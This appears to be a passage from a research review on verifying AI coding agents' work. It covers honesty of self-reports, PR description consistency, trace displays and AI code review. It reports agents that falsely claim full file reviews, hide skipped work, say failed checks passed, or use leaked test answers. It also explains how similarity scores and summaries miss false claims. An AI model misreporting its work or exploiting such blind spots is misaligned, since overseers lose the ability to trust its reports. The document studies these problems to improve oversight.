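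The test for incomplete work is lenient, because a file counts as "touched" if a tool showed the agent at least one line that appears nowhere else in the task's files. A judge model then decides whether the final response admits the gap, leaves it out, or claims a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds of response misleading.

They ran 12 models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks:

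| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
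| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| All runs | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% | 80.4% |

How models rank on honesty can depend on whether a test counts omissions as well as false claims. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it did not mention skipped files in more than half its runs. A test that counted only false claims would have ranked it the most honest of the twelve models.

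Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew the review was incomplete. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and only 1.8% of the time otherwise. The false claim therefore doesn't itself cause the misses, but it removes the reader's reason to check what the agent skipped.

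An agent's claim to have covered every file can mislead even when it is true, because reading one line of a file counts as touching it. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

Splitting the work among several agents improved coverage but not honesty. In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that take on parts of a task. Requiring them raised the share of runs that touched every file. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the response was misleading in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model.

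These rates are not estimates for everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against that model. Newer models have come out since, including the one behind FaithDetector.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, and compared their final reports with the record. All nine reports that the record did not support were claims of completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or only partial success. With only 21 such reports, the true error rate for admissions could be above 10%, but the difference makes sense because an agent has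 little to gain from inventing a failure.

Agents sometimes claim to have completed work when a result they have already received contradicts the claim. *VISTA* (2026), which tests agents on building web applications from visual designs, found that in 8.3% of runs a check failed and the agent then claimed it had passed. In one run, a script for checking a job-board site stopped because a download program was missing, but the agent's closing message said the login and page checks had succeeded.

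### Do pull request descriptions match the code?

A pull request description is easier to check than a final message, because the diff is right beside it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared the two in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each a consistency score

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

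The scope check compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type check looks at whether, for example, a description that mentions tests comes with a changed test file. The task-type check looks at whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. Only 406 pull requests (1.7%) scored below 0.61, the cut-off for high inconsistency.

In a comparison with human judgements of 600 pull requests, 74% of those the score flagged were misaligned, and it flagged only 55% of the misaligned ones. The true share of misaligned pull requests is therefore probably above 1.7%, though still small.

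People then sorted 432 partly or fully misaligned descriptions into eight types. The most common was the "phantom change", where the description claims a change that isn't in the code (45.4%). Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were incomplete or contained placeholder text.

Projects accepted 28.3% of highly inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. The inconsistent ones that were merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for the others. This difference in time is based on only 115 merged pull requests, and it varied by agent. For OpenAI Codex, inconsistent pull requests took 38.6 hours and the others 5.7. For GitHub Copilot, the inconsistent ones were faster, though there were only eight.

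Bad descriptions may not have caused all these rejections and delays. Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406 inconsistent pull requests, and projects accepted just 3.4% of Copilot's. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Their advice suggests that some phantom changes were plans for work that the agent never finished, and a project would reject unfinished work however well the agent described it. Inconsistency was still associated with acceptance and merge time after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but none of these controls identifies abandoned work.

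Two other studies found that agents describe their changes about as well as people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by humans. It measured how closely each description matched its diff by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, agents averaged 0.936 and humans 0.929 with one model, and 0.825 and 0.782 with another. Agents also scored slightly higher on vocabulary shared between the description and the diff.

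In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents' messages for individual commits matched the code better than humans' did (a median similarity of 0.72, against 0.68). For whole pull requests, agents did slightly worse than humans (0.86, against 0.88). They conclude that agents describe single steps precisely but are less good at combining them into an overall account.

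These results and the low rate of high inconsistency are good evidence that most descriptions are about the change they accompany. By these measures, agents are not clearly worse than humans at describing their changes. This fits with Newman and colleagues' survey, in which more developers thought descriptions had gained context than lost it. The description is usually a reasonable guide for a reviewer who wants to know roughly what a pull request does before reading it.

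But similarity scores are bad at detecting a single false sentence. A simple word-based version shows why. Suppose a description contains 40 different words, the diff contains 60, and they have 30 in common. If each word counts once, their cosine similarity is

30 / √(40 × 60) = 0.612

Now the agent adds the false sentence "All tests pass" to the description. Of its three new words, only "tests" also occurs in the diff, so the similarity becomes 31 / √(43 × 60) = 0.610. This is the most dangerous sentence in the description, but it hardly changes the score, and "All tests fail" would have the same effect.

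Embeddings take account of meaning as well as words, but they still condense a whole text into one list of numbers. In the delivery function example, the agent dropped an equals sign when it moved the code. The description "Moves the delivery charge function to its own file without changing its behaviour" would still match the diff closely because most of it is true, even though its most important claim, that the behaviour is unchanged, is false.

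The scores also cluster too tightly to separate good descriptions from bad. In Ogenrwot and Businge's first model, half of the agents' descriptions scored between 0.914 and 0.961, and the lowest score was 0.724. To interpret a score of 0.93, we would need to know what score the model gives a description paired with the wrong diff. Gong and colleagues tested an embedding model as a detector of inconsistency. It flagged 60% of all pull requests, and in their validation sample only about 8% of its flags were correct.

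For whole pull requests, Pham and Ghaleb measured how similar the description was to the commit messages. The agent typically wrote both, so repeating a false claim in each would raise the similarity score. Ogenrwot and Businge looked only at merged pull requests, which excludes most of the highly inconsistent ones that Gong and colleagues found.

The 1.7% for pull requests and the 37% for self-reports in SWE-chat are therefore compatible. The 1.7% is the share of descriptions that are badly mismatched with the code as a whole, and the 37% is the share of self-reports with at least one claim the records don't support.

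Readers may also respond to the form of a description as much as its accuracy. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* that reviewers responded faster to better-structured descriptions, which had more headings and lists. This may be because the changes themselves were easier to review, but a well-structured description can still contain false claims.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

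A diff can't confirm that all tests pass, because it doesn't record what anyone ran. Several of these studies therefore propose attaching evidence to each claim. An action claim, such as "I edited the checkout page", should link to the log entry for the edit, and an outcome claim, such as "the checkout page works", to the check that verified it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review tools mark outcome claims that have no such check in the log.

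The link has to lead to the right evidence, as the earlier cases show:

| Claim | What the agent had | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | A search through the test files | A run of all the tests on the final version |
| The plugin should "start normally" | A start with a mock client | A start inside OpenCode |
| "Done" | A push to the wrong repository | The requested pull request containing the new commit |
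| "Deployed and healthy" | A health check on the old version | A health check that names the new version |

Yang and colleagues want the agent to state in its self-report, for each important claim, the version it checked, the conditions of the check, the record of the result and anything still unverified. In the plugin message, the agent would then have said that the plugin started successfully with a mock client and that starting it inside OpenCode was still unchecked. The user would have lost nothing and would have known what to try next.

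*TRACER* (2026) has a similar scheme for agents that answer questions using tools. Each sentence of an answer comes with a record of the tool result behind it, the relevant passage, and whether the sentence quotes, summarizes or draws an inference from that passage. The inference label would be especially useful in code review, since many overstatements are inferences presented as results.

When an agent links to evidence for its claims, some of the links may be bad. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes evidence that an agent cites from evidence that someone has judged to support the claim. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends getting the evidence from the system that holds the facts. If an agent claims to have updated a database, this means inspecting the database's structure and running a test on an isolated copy rather than asking the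 agent again.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that records an agent's work without the agent's help. It runs alongside an ordinary Codex session and copies the agent's messages, commands and results by fixed rules. A second agent then groups these records into steps and draws links between them, such as "supports" from a finding to a claim, or "checked by" from a change to a test. A reviewer can start at the final claim and follow the links back to the original output.

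The copied records can be trusted as records, but Kim and colleagues point out that the groups and links are an interpretation. If the second agent is as lenient as the checker in the omission study, it will draw "supports" links that a careful reader would reject, making unsupported claims look better documented than before. The researchers demonstrated the tool on two sessions and did not measure whether it helped reviewers catch more errors.

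Correct evidence does not always settle the verdict. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) treats recording what a check found and working out what the check covers as separate tasks, and agents can succeed at one and fail at the other. In one experiment, all 122 verdicts the agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported the facts.

Links that start from claims also can't expose omissions, because an action the self-report leaves out has no claim to link from. A tool would also have to list the deleted files, failed checks and unopened documents that the self-report doesn't mention. Otherwise, an agent could avoid unsupported claims by saying less. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the supporting code. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error, but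 it would also remove the accurate report of the other six. The researchers propose testing any scoring system on an overstated, an accurate and an overcautious account of the same work, to check that the accurate one scores best.

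## How people check an agent's work from a condensed trace

A reviewer who doubts an agent's self-report can check the trace, the account of the agent's steps that the software shows to users, usually as text with screenshots or tool output. A trace can show a failed search or an unopened file that the final message leaves out. But according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, the record of a single run can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), making it at least as long as a novel. Most interfaces therefore condense the record, and the reviewer's chance of catching a mistake depends on which details they keep.

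### Four ways to shorten a trace

Suppose a family of two adults and two small children asks an agent how much they would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with daily tickets for four visits. The agent can't find the youth ticket price, so it uses an estimate and carries on. Each way of condensing the trace treats that estimate differently:

| Operation | What the reviewer sees | What it discards |
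|---|---|---|
| Grouping steps | One box labelled "find ticket prices" | The individual actions, until the reviewer opens the box |
| Summarising a group | "Collected adult and youth prices" | Failed attempts, exact values and doubts |
| Linking statements to evidence | A price that opens a screenshot | Every page and log entry that no statement refers to |
| Listing requirements and assumptions | "Covers four visits" and "assumes the youth price" | The order of the work, and whatever is missing from the list |

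Grouping loses the least information, because the actions are still there. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that gives each subtask a card with icons for the agent's actions. Larger icons mark actions that took longer, and red icons mark actions that failed. The colour helps reviewers spot commands that crashed, but an estimated price would not be red, because nothing technically failed.

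Summarising is riskier because a model selects what to include and writes new sentences about it. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred displays based on observable actions.

Condensed displays help people find things they have been told to look for. Yan and colleagues tested 20 people, who answered 95% of questions about traces correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with ordinary logs, and took 44 seconds per question instead of 100. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) had eight people look up facts such as how an agent had spent its time. Accuracy was 93% with its display and 80% with an existing one, and the average time fell from 145 seconds to 90. The quiz also told participants where to find the relevant information. The five participants who tried *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) also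 had specific things to find, such as a run in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times.

A reviewer rarely has such a question. Nobody tells the family to check where the youth price came from, and even asking a reviewer where a run went wrong reveals that it did.

### Small errors in a long trace

The best evidence on finding unknown errors comes from three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which a person supervises an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran each study with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026).

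Magentic-UI's ordinary trace contains the plan, a description of every action and a summary of each group of actions, with a series of screenshots alongside. In the first study, participants set the agent three tasks to run at the same time. They could edit its plan, take over the browser or try again, so the results are those of the person and the agent together:

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
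|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant order | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the savings from aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Small errors changed the results. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes. The text trace listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible on the screen.

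In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed but still didn't get the right answer. The other three may have had little reason to look, since a total based on a sensible guess looks much like a correct one. Many participants focused on the final answer, or examined the trace only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. Nine of the 12 complained that the trace was long, repetitive or hard to follow. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

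### A flowchart, a cited summary and a requirements list

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays:

- The flowchart has a box for each important action and arrows for the order.
- The cited summary explains the answer in a short text with underlined phrases. Clicking on one opens the screenshots behind it.
- The requirements list, which the researchers call a specification, is a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be correct. Below it are the assumptions the agent made.

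All three displays led to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and participants could still open the full trace. They had to imagine returning to a finished task and decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They could also answer that there was too little information to tell, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study.

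| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements list | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 seconds |

The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages. People using the requirements list did best on both measures, so they weren't simply more suspicious. But the gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgements, and each display was tested with a different set of three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

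Even if the advantage is real, the list may not be the only cause. With the list, participants spent over two minutes longer on each answer and turned to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary. Some found the list so detached from the agent's work that they had to go back and reconstruct what had happened, which may be how they caught some of the errors.

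### The new display against the old one

The third study was a fairer test. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the requirements and assumptions next to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the outcome was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with a version of the old one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks appeared with each, and asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer.

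| | Old display | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when the participant caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when the participant accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

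The effect size is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The intervals are very wide, and only the last one excludes zero, barely. The new display may have saved a lot of time or none, and a moderate gain or loss in accuracy is also possible.

The small rise in accuracy did not come from catching more errors. The averages published for each type of verdict are consistent with these counts:

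| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The catch rate was therefore 54% with both displays, and the whole improvement from 73% to 77% consists of two fewer false alarms.

Confidence also became less informative. With the old display, participants who accepted an answer were surer when it was right (5.1 on average) than when it was wrong (3.6). With the new one, they were about equally sure either way (4.7 and 4.8). Doubt could therefore have been a useful reason to look again with the old display, but not with the new one. Participants missed only 11 errors with each display, so the true change could be much smaller.

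The researchers wrote all the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand. That made the test generous, since a model doing the same job would make mistakes of its own. But the test was realistic in that the annotations followed the trace even where it was false. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the requirement got a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

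Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have reduced the difference between the two displays. It also suggests that 54% is optimistic for everyday use, since several participants said they wouldn't normally go to so much trouble.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". The steps may well have been logical, since a careful person would look up the ticket prices, multiply by four and compare the total with the price of the passes. But the agent carried out one of those steps incorrectly, and a flowchart can show the same "find youth price" box whether the number came from the aquarium or from a guess.

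A sensible plan is weak evidence because agents usually have one even when they get the answer wrong. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and a reasonable-looking plan accompanies 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. (These numbers are invented.) Seeing such a plan raises the probability that the answer is right from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%

Now suppose the reviewer checks whether every price appears on the official website, and this is true of 95% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones. If they all do, the probability that the answer is right rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or 70%. The second check is narrower and duller than the first, but it gives the reviewer far more information.

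The mere presence of evidence can also persuade people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". In the third study, participants often checked the parts that were clearly right or wrong, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

People also use the process to catch mistakes, so hiding it isn't a solution. One participant in the second study rejected an answer after noticing that the agent never checked whether the writer of a review had children, which the task required. The third study's display linked the requirements to the trace to help people catch mistakes without trusting an answer just because the process looked reasonable. Participants who accepted wrong answers cited a reasonable process less often than in the second study, but participants overall still missed nearly half the errors.

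### Assumptions, dead ends and things not found

A flowchart or cited summary shows what the agent did and found. When a search finds nothing, there is no page to cite, and the summary can give the total without mentioning that anything is missing. A requirements list has a place to record the gap, such as "youth price: not found". One participant ranked the list first for this reason and felt that the other two displays had conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

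Displaying an agent's assumptions is useful because the reviewer may know something that the agent doesn't. The aquarium's website shows separate prices for Washington State residents when visitors tick a box. Magentic-UI's agent consistently assumed that the family lived elsewhere. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that they were residents. In both cases it took the easiest route through the site. A reviewer has to know where the family lives to tell whether either assumption is wrong, and only two of the 12 participants in the first study noticed the one about the aquarium. If the assumption were written out, the family could quickly confirm or correct it.

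But the list of assumptions can be incomplete. Two participants in the third study were rightly suspicious when an answer came with few or no assumptions, because a short list may mean that the task was simple or that the annotator missed some. All 12 participants thought on at least one task that the agent hadn't searched thoroughly enough. The ticks beside the requirements don't show whether it did, because they don't cover what was on the pages it never opened.

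*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to research agents, which read papers and run experiments for an hour or more. The tool draws a run as a tree whose branches include directions that the agent postponed or ruled out. The average run had about 22 postponed options and six ruled-out ones. In a study with 14 researchers, the comparison display presented the same information in running text, but participants often couldn't find it. Their median rating of how well they understood the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with the tree and 3.8 without it.

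One participant who kept using Atlas in their own work had concluded from a chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Reviewers need to catch this kind of error, but this is a single case. Suh and colleagues measured opinions and workload, not accuracy, and the third Magentic-UI study is a good reason not to treat people's confidence in a display as proof that it helps them catch more errors.

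### Summaries of summaries

A very long trace may need several rounds of summarising. AI safety researchers have explored this idea as a way to supervise work too long for people to read. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise novels in steps that people could judge without having read the book.

GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, so the software cut each book into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. It then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated the process until one summary of at most 384 tokens remained, more than 300 times shorter than the original text of about 120,000 tokens.

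People who had read the books gave over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but its average score was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the individual steps, because errors at each level carried over into the levels above.

Some of these errors were false statements. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model was given only that passage and summarized the request as a marriage proposal. Other errors were omissions. If an author builds up a romance through small details, each may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the book summary can miss a main theme.

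An omission at one level is permanent at every level above it, because the model writing the next summary has only the lower summaries to work from. If each round keeps a particular detail with probability s, the chance that the detail survives k rounds is

sᵏ

assuming that the rounds are independent. With s = 0.8 and four rounds, which was typical for a book, this is 41%. The aquarium estimate could disappear in the first round:

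| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Log | Found no youth price on the ticket page; used an estimate |
| Step summary | Collected adult and youth prices |
| Stage summary | Compared the cost of daily tickets and annual passes |
| Final summary | Annual passes are cheaper for four visits |

Each of the last two lines fairly summarizes the line above it, so a reviewer who checks the final summary against the stage summary, or the stage summary against the step summary, will find nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues had people judge the book summaries this way, each against only its direct input. They would have preferred to let people consult the original text, but didn't because of the models' limited context and the extra complexity. Current models can take in much more text, so they need fewer rounds of summarizing.

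Keeping every level of summary helps readers catch false statements, because they can trace a claim back to the original passage and see that the proposal was an invitation to dance. It doesn't help them notice omissions, and neither do the links in a self-report.

### Searching and clustering many transcripts

A reviewer who needs a detail that the condensed trace left out has to go back to the full record, preferably with a question in mind. Docent, a tool from the AI research lab Transluce, lets people do this for hundreds of runs at once. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a user types a question, such as whether the agent ever did anything irrelevant to its task. A language model then reads the transcripts and writes a short description of each match. A large model proposes categories for grouping the matches, and a smaller one assigns each description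 to a category.

Meng and colleagues used Docent to examine GPT-4o's attempts at InterCode, a set of computer security puzzles. The agent had solved 68.6% of them, over 79 tasks with five attempts each. When the researchers had Docent cluster the reasons the agent got stuck, they saw that it had often tried to use software that wasn't installed. After they installed the missing programs and switched on network access, the agent solved 78%. A reviewer reading one transcript would have seen a single failed command, but the clusters showed that the test environment was at fault. In another set of puzzles, a search for "unintended shortcuts" found a task whose answer was in a configuration file the agent could read. After the researchers removed the answer, the agent failed all ten attempts.

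Transcript search can therefore find details too small for any general summary, but only if somebody thinks to ask about them. Asking "Did the agent use a number it couldn't find?" would probably turn up the estimated youth price, while asking about failed commands would miss it.

The search also makes mistakes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries "often contain false positives". In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used Docent on some of the 21,730 agent runs they collected and found agents that looked up a test's answers online or booked flights with the wrong credit card. These results show that the search can find real problems, but not what share of them it finds. Meng and colleagues suggest building a benchmark of problems in agent transcripts to measure both false positives and misses. Without those measurements, a reviewer whose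 search finds nothing can't tell how likely it is that the search missed a problem.

Newer versions of Docent let a coding agent design the whole analysis, so the reviewer has a second agent's work to check. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such agents may misread data or pick convenient examples, and that these mistakes aren't apparent in the final output. Docent therefore shows every database query and every instruction to the reading model, with citations to the transcripts, and waits for the user's approval before the model starts reading. The example plan selects 200 successful runs on a programming test and has a model score each for cheating.

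Citations make it easier to reject a false finding, but they don't remove the weakness that Wu and colleagues found in book summaries. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the tool's documentation, describes one step that reads each transcript separately and another that clusters the results. If a pattern consists of details that look harmless within each transcript, the first step may discard them all, leaving the second with nothing to cluster.

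Simpler methods avoid some of these problems. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests counting messages and searching for fixed phrases, such as error messages, before using a language model. A search for "estimate" or "not found" takes almost no compute and never overlooks an exact match, but it misses every other wording. No method can find an event that the log didn't record. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends first confirming that the log covers everything needed to answer the question, then having people test the search instructions on transcripts that weren't used to write them.

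Reviewers can also put an upper bound on how many problem transcripts the search missed by reading a random sample of those it did not flag. If they read n of these and find no problem, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the unflagged transcripts contain it. For a sample of 60, the bound is 5%, so if the search left 2,000 transcripts unflagged, up to 100 of them could still contain the problem.

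## Pass marks, risk scores and review comments

A reviewer with no time for even a condensed trace can go by a signal, such as a green tick beside the tests, a "low risk" label, or a comment on one line. These signals are summaries too, but they condense so much that the reviewer can't see what went into them. Each is easy to mistake for something broader:

| Signal | What it is computed from | What a reviewer may wrongly infer |
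|---|---|---|
| Green tick | The results of the tests and other checks that ran | The change meets all its requirements |
| AI review comment | A problem that a model found in one place | The lines without comments are sound |
| AI reviewer's verdict | A model's reading of the change, sometimes with tests it ran itself | Something has examined the change thoroughly |
| Risk label | How often similar changes caused trouble in the past | This change is correct |

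### How much a passing check proves

A tick is useful only to the extent that faulty changes don't get one. In Dristi and Dwyer's study, about 26% of the AI rewrites were faulty, and 22% of the faulty ones passed all the tests. If every sound rewrite passed as well, about 7% of those with a tick would be faulty. That is a large improvement on 26%, but the tests missed all the remaining faults, and once every change in the queue has a tick, the tick can't help a reviewer find them.

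Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people behave in this position. The researchers had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct function, one with a silent defect that the checks missed, and one with a defect that made the checks fail and a comment exposing the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. They had to get a pass before handing over each function, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

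Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they handed over the code with a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 that it met every requirement. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second).

The misses were not simply a result of people doing nothing after they saw the tick. In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Across all the tasks, the attempts ended like this:

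| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference to the rate. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

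Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful, and that a single success can undo this. The evidence is weak, because the 11 tasks came from six people. The overall rate was also about the same whether the silent defect came before the visible failure (39%) or after it (40%), so 9% is further from the usual rate than 50% is. A failure followed by a success seems unlikely to leave people much less careful than no failure at all, so chance may explain much of the gap.

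After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. Participants then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose them better. One participant concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers rarely get such feedback in ordinary work, where a silent defect may not surface for months.

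The experiment can't show how many of the misses the tick caused, because no group worked without checks for comparison. One participant said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct", which suggests that the tick caused some of them. But others might have missed the same defects without it.

Dissanayake and colleagues propose that tools show what passing checks establish and which requirements remain untested. For the billing function, the display might read "4 checks passed, none with a refund". They did not test this idea, but such a message would have pointed participants to the input they needed.

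### AI review comments and where people look

An AI reviewer reads the diff, usually searches the rest of the project, and attaches comments to particular lines. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes from public projects, each containing a bug that people had found and confirmed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments for 71.9% of the changes. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the change was merged, but only 64.2% of those that people had discovered later.

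On 800 changes from one company's private projects, the AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there could not be inferred from the diff alone. The reviewers spent most of their time reading and searching, and even the best model ran code in fewer than 10% of its turns. Some reviewers also relied on misleading descriptions or code comments. An AI reviewer may therefore have read and misinterpreted a line that it left without a comment. Every change in the test contained a known bug, so the test didn't measure how often these reviewers flag sound code.

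People who receive such comments may search less widely themselves. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started without an existing review, a third started from a review by ChatGPT (then using GPT-4), and a third started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as AI output.

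| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had searched as well as they did alone, and if their misses had been unrelated to ChatGPT's, together they would have found about

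1 − (1 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.42) = 71%

They found 50%. The calculation is rough, because it mixes a median with an average, and the same issues are probably easy for both people and models to find. But developers who started from ChatGPT's review found hardly any planted issues that the review hadn't already listed. They reported more issues in total, but most of the extra ones were minor.

A typical review covered about as many lines with ChatGPT's help as without it, but developers who started from the same AI review tended to comment on the same lines. A second reviewer is therefore less likely to notice what the first one missed if both start from the same AI comments.

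The AI reviews also did not save time, because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant, but with only 24 reviews in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants also reviewed complete programs of 75 to 528 lines rather than changes to a larger project.

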